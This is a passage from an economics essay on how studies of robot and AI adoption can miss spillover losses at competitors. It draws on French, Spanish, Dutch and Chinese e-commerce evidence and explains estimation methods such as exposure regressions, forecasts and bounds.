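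To measure the effect on competitors, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated each firm's exposure, the share of its market held by robot adopters. A firm might make 70 percent of its sales in an industry where adopters have 30 percent of the market, and the rest in one where they have 10 percent. Its exposure would be 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24 percent. The regression compares firms with the same main industry but different secondary industries, which keeps the main industry's general decline from being counted as an effect of robots. The comparison still assumes that firms with different secondary industries would otherwise have grown at similar rates.

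Each additional 10 points of exposure went with a 2.5 percent fall in employment, with a standard error of 1.1. Once the regression included exposure, the adopters' own gain dropped from 5.4 to 3.5 percent and was no longer statistically significant. For the average industry, the two effects add up as follows:

| Contribution to industry employment | Percent |
|---|---|
| Growth at adopters | +0.7 |
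| Losses from competitors' adoption | −3.9 |
| Total | −3.2 |

Multiplying the original 5.4 percent by the adopters' 20 percent of employment would have given a gain of 1.1 percent, so ignoring competitors gets the sign wrong. The total is imprecise, though, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of exposure alone runs from roughly no change to a fall of 6.5 percent. The sample also excludes firms that opened or closed during the period. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the calculation omits jobs created in other industries when robots make manufacturing more productive.

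Later studies mostly confirm that adopters grow while their competitors shrink. In Spain, *Robots and firms* found that adoption raised employment by about 10 percent and output by 20 to 25 percent within four years. A VoxEU summary of this research, also titled *Robots and firms*, reports that non-adopters lose 10 percent of their jobs when robot users' share of industry sales rises from zero to one half. That is about 2 percent of jobs for every 10 percentage points, close to the French estimate.

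Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, found a 4 percent employment gain at Dutch firms that adopted robots. Among non-adopters, a one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' adoption reduced hours by 6 percent and value added by 4.4 percent. They used earlier robot adoption in South Korea and Taiwan as an instrument for adoption by Dutch competitors. The same increase in competitors' adoption raised hourly wages at non-adopters by 3 percent for workers outside routine manual jobs, probably because robot users were competing to hire them. A simple comparison of wages at adopters and non-adopters would therefore understate how much these workers gained.

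Estimates of the effect on total industry employment differ. In *Robots and Work*, Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025) estimate that employment rose by 15 percent at US plants that adopted robots, but that gains and losses roughly cancelled out within each industry. In *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) studied a wider range of modern equipment in France and found that investment raised industry employment, but only in industries that face competition from imports. Some of the firms that lose customers in those industries are abroad, and their job losses do not appear in French data, so national employment can rise even if world employment does not.

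### Small sellers on a Chinese e-commerce platform

The most direct evidence on whether AI adopters merely take sales from others comes from online retail. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software sellers use to run their shops. Testing began in March 2024. From April the system could produce and edit product images, videos and titles. From July it could also suggest products and suppliers, compare a shop with its competitors, and help with promotions, customer service and delivery. Sellers got one month free and then paid 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

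The platform's logs record each seller's use of AI month by month, which avoids most of the problems of dating adoption from surveys and job advertisements. Barwick and colleagues linked the logs to sales from October 2023 to July 2025, and focused on sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000). They matched adopters with similar sellers and compared changes in their outcomes. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent and orders by 47.0 percent, so the average order was worth only about 3 percent more. Estimates that used an instrument for adoption confirmed the results.

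The smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains. Gains were also larger in markets where demand was hard to predict and buyers had trouble finding suitable products. Adopters reached more customers, changed their listings more often and spent less staff time on each order. Barwick and colleagues conclude that AI helped by making routine work cheaper and by giving buyers and sellers better information.

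A gain of 51.6 percent could still come entirely from other sellers on the platform. A better listing may move up the search results and push a competitor's listing down. The instrument addresses only sellers' reasons for adopting, so the estimate still compares adopters with sellers that may have lost customers to them.

Barwick and colleagues therefore also looked at whole product categories. If AI helps by improving information, categories where information was poor beforehand should grow more after its introduction. If adopters only took sales from other sellers in the same category, the category total would not change. Existing sellers' total sales rose more in the categories with poorer information, and more new sellers and products appeared there. They conclude that AI expanded markets rather than only shifting sales from non-adopters to adopters.

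This is good evidence against pure diversion within categories, but some diversion is still possible. Suppose a category has sales of 100, and adopters' sales grow by 50 percent, from 30 to 45, while other sellers' sales fall by 7 percent, from 70 to about 65. The category grows by 10 percent, but a third of the adopters' gain has come from their competitors. The DiD estimate is 57 percent, although the effect on adopters is 50 percent.

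The category comparison also has a missing intercept. It measures only how much more some categories grew than others, so it can't detect an effect common to the whole platform. If shoppers have a fixed budget, extra spending on clothes may mean less spending on kitchenware. Some of the new sales may have come from other websites or physical shops, which the platform's records don't cover.

The results may not apply to larger firms or to firms that buy a general-purpose chatbot. This AI was ready to use in software the sellers already had, and it drew on data from the whole platform, which few firms could obtain on their own. The sales figures also do not show what happened to employment. With 47 percent more orders, total staff time falls only if the time per order falls by more than 32 percent.

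### Ways to estimate the missing part

Comparing whole markets accounts for gains and losses that offset each other within a market. *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) compares French commuting zones and finds that employment and wages rose more in zones that invested more in modern equipment. The method assumes that spillovers do not cross market boundaries, which is doubtful for software or online services that firms sell nationwide. It also assumes that markets with more adoption were otherwise on the same trend as the others. This may not hold, since in Denmark most of the employment decline in exposed industries was unrelated to adoption. There are also far fewer markets than firms, so the estimates are less precise.

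Researchers can instead keep the firm-level data and add a measure of competitors' adoption, as the French robot study did:

y_it = a_i + b_t + β·D_it + γ·R_it + e_it

R_it is the share of other firms in firm i's group, such as its industry or region, that have adopted AI. Because R_it differs between firms in the same period, the period intercept does not absorb it. The coefficient γ captures only spillovers within the groups the researcher chose and still omits any effects common to all groups.

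Huber (2021), in *Estimating General Equilibrium Spillovers of Large-Scale Shocks*, shows that the choice of groups can easily mislead. When the German bank Commerzbank cut its lending, firms that borrowed from it reduced employment. Other firms in the same product market appeared to be affected about as much. When Huber added a measure of how many firms in the region borrowed from the bank, the estimated product-market spillover shrank and became statistically insignificant, while the regional spillover was large. Omitting one kind of spillover can even give the estimate of another the wrong sign.

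Errors in recording adoption are another danger, and a serious one in studies of AI. Suppose AI raises adopters' output by 10 percent with no spillovers to other firms, but the records miss a third of adopters.

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| True adoption rate | 60% | 15% |
| Recorded adoption rate | 40% | 10% |
| Hidden users among recorded non-adopters | 33% | 6% |
| Average gain of recorded non-adopters | 3.3% | 0.6% |

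In the industry with more adoption, more of the firms recorded as non-adopters are actually using AI. They do better as a result, which looks like a benefit from their competitors' AI and could hide a real loss of customers in the estimate. When Huber deliberately added errors to data on which firms borrowed from Commerzbank, the estimated direct effect fell to almost nothing and the estimated regional spillover more than doubled. He recommends checking for spillovers on firms that theory suggests should be unaffected. For AI, a firm that sells only abroad should not lose sales when its neighbours win local customers, so an apparent effect on its sales would be a warning that the spillover estimate may be wrong.

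Firms in another market can be a cleaner comparison group. In the economy with 1,000 workers, comparing adopters with unaffected firms elsewhere gives the true 6 percent, and comparing the adopters' competitors with the same outside firms gives −2 percent. This requires the outside firms to be on the same trend and to have no links with the adopters. These requirements conflict because the most similar firms are often close competitors. Markets where nobody uses AI are also getting harder to find.

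Researchers can avoid using comparison firms by forecasting, from each firm's own past data, what it would have done if no firm had adopted AI. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) considers this approach alongside the usual one. A forecast made from data before anyone adopted AI cannot contain spillovers, so the forecast errors of adopters and non-adopters estimate A and C separately. But those errors also include the effects of everything else that changed, such as interest rates. The Danish study used forecasts of this kind and subtracted the non-adopters' errors from the adopters'. This removes shocks common to both groups, but it puts any spillover on non-adopters back into the estimate.

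Surveys can also provide an economy-wide total. The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* describes how to calculate one by weighting executives' answers about their own firms by employment. Using executives' reports, Baslandze and colleagues found little evidence that AI would reduce total employment in the near term. Such totals include spillovers only if executives recognise them. In the economy with 1,000 workers, adopters would report a gain of 6 percent. If their competitors did not realise that AI had caused their lost sales, they would report no effect, and the survey total would be a 1.5 percent rise in employment.

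An explicit model of the economy can in principle cover every channel, including adoption by all firms, but its results depend on assumptions that are hard to check. In the example with falling prices, customers did not respond much to price, and universal adoption lowered each firm's revenue by 9 percent. If a 1 percent price cut instead led customers to buy 2 percent more, universal adoption would raise revenue by 5 percent. The DiD estimate is 9.5 log points in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which model is right.

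Where none of these methods is credible, researchers can still put bounds on the size of the spillover. Suppose a study's DiD estimate for employment is 8 percent, adopters account for a quarter of employment, and industry evidence suggests that competitors lost between 0 and 4 percent of their jobs because of AI. The effect on adopters is then between 4 and 8 percent, and the effect on total employment is between −2 and +2 percent.
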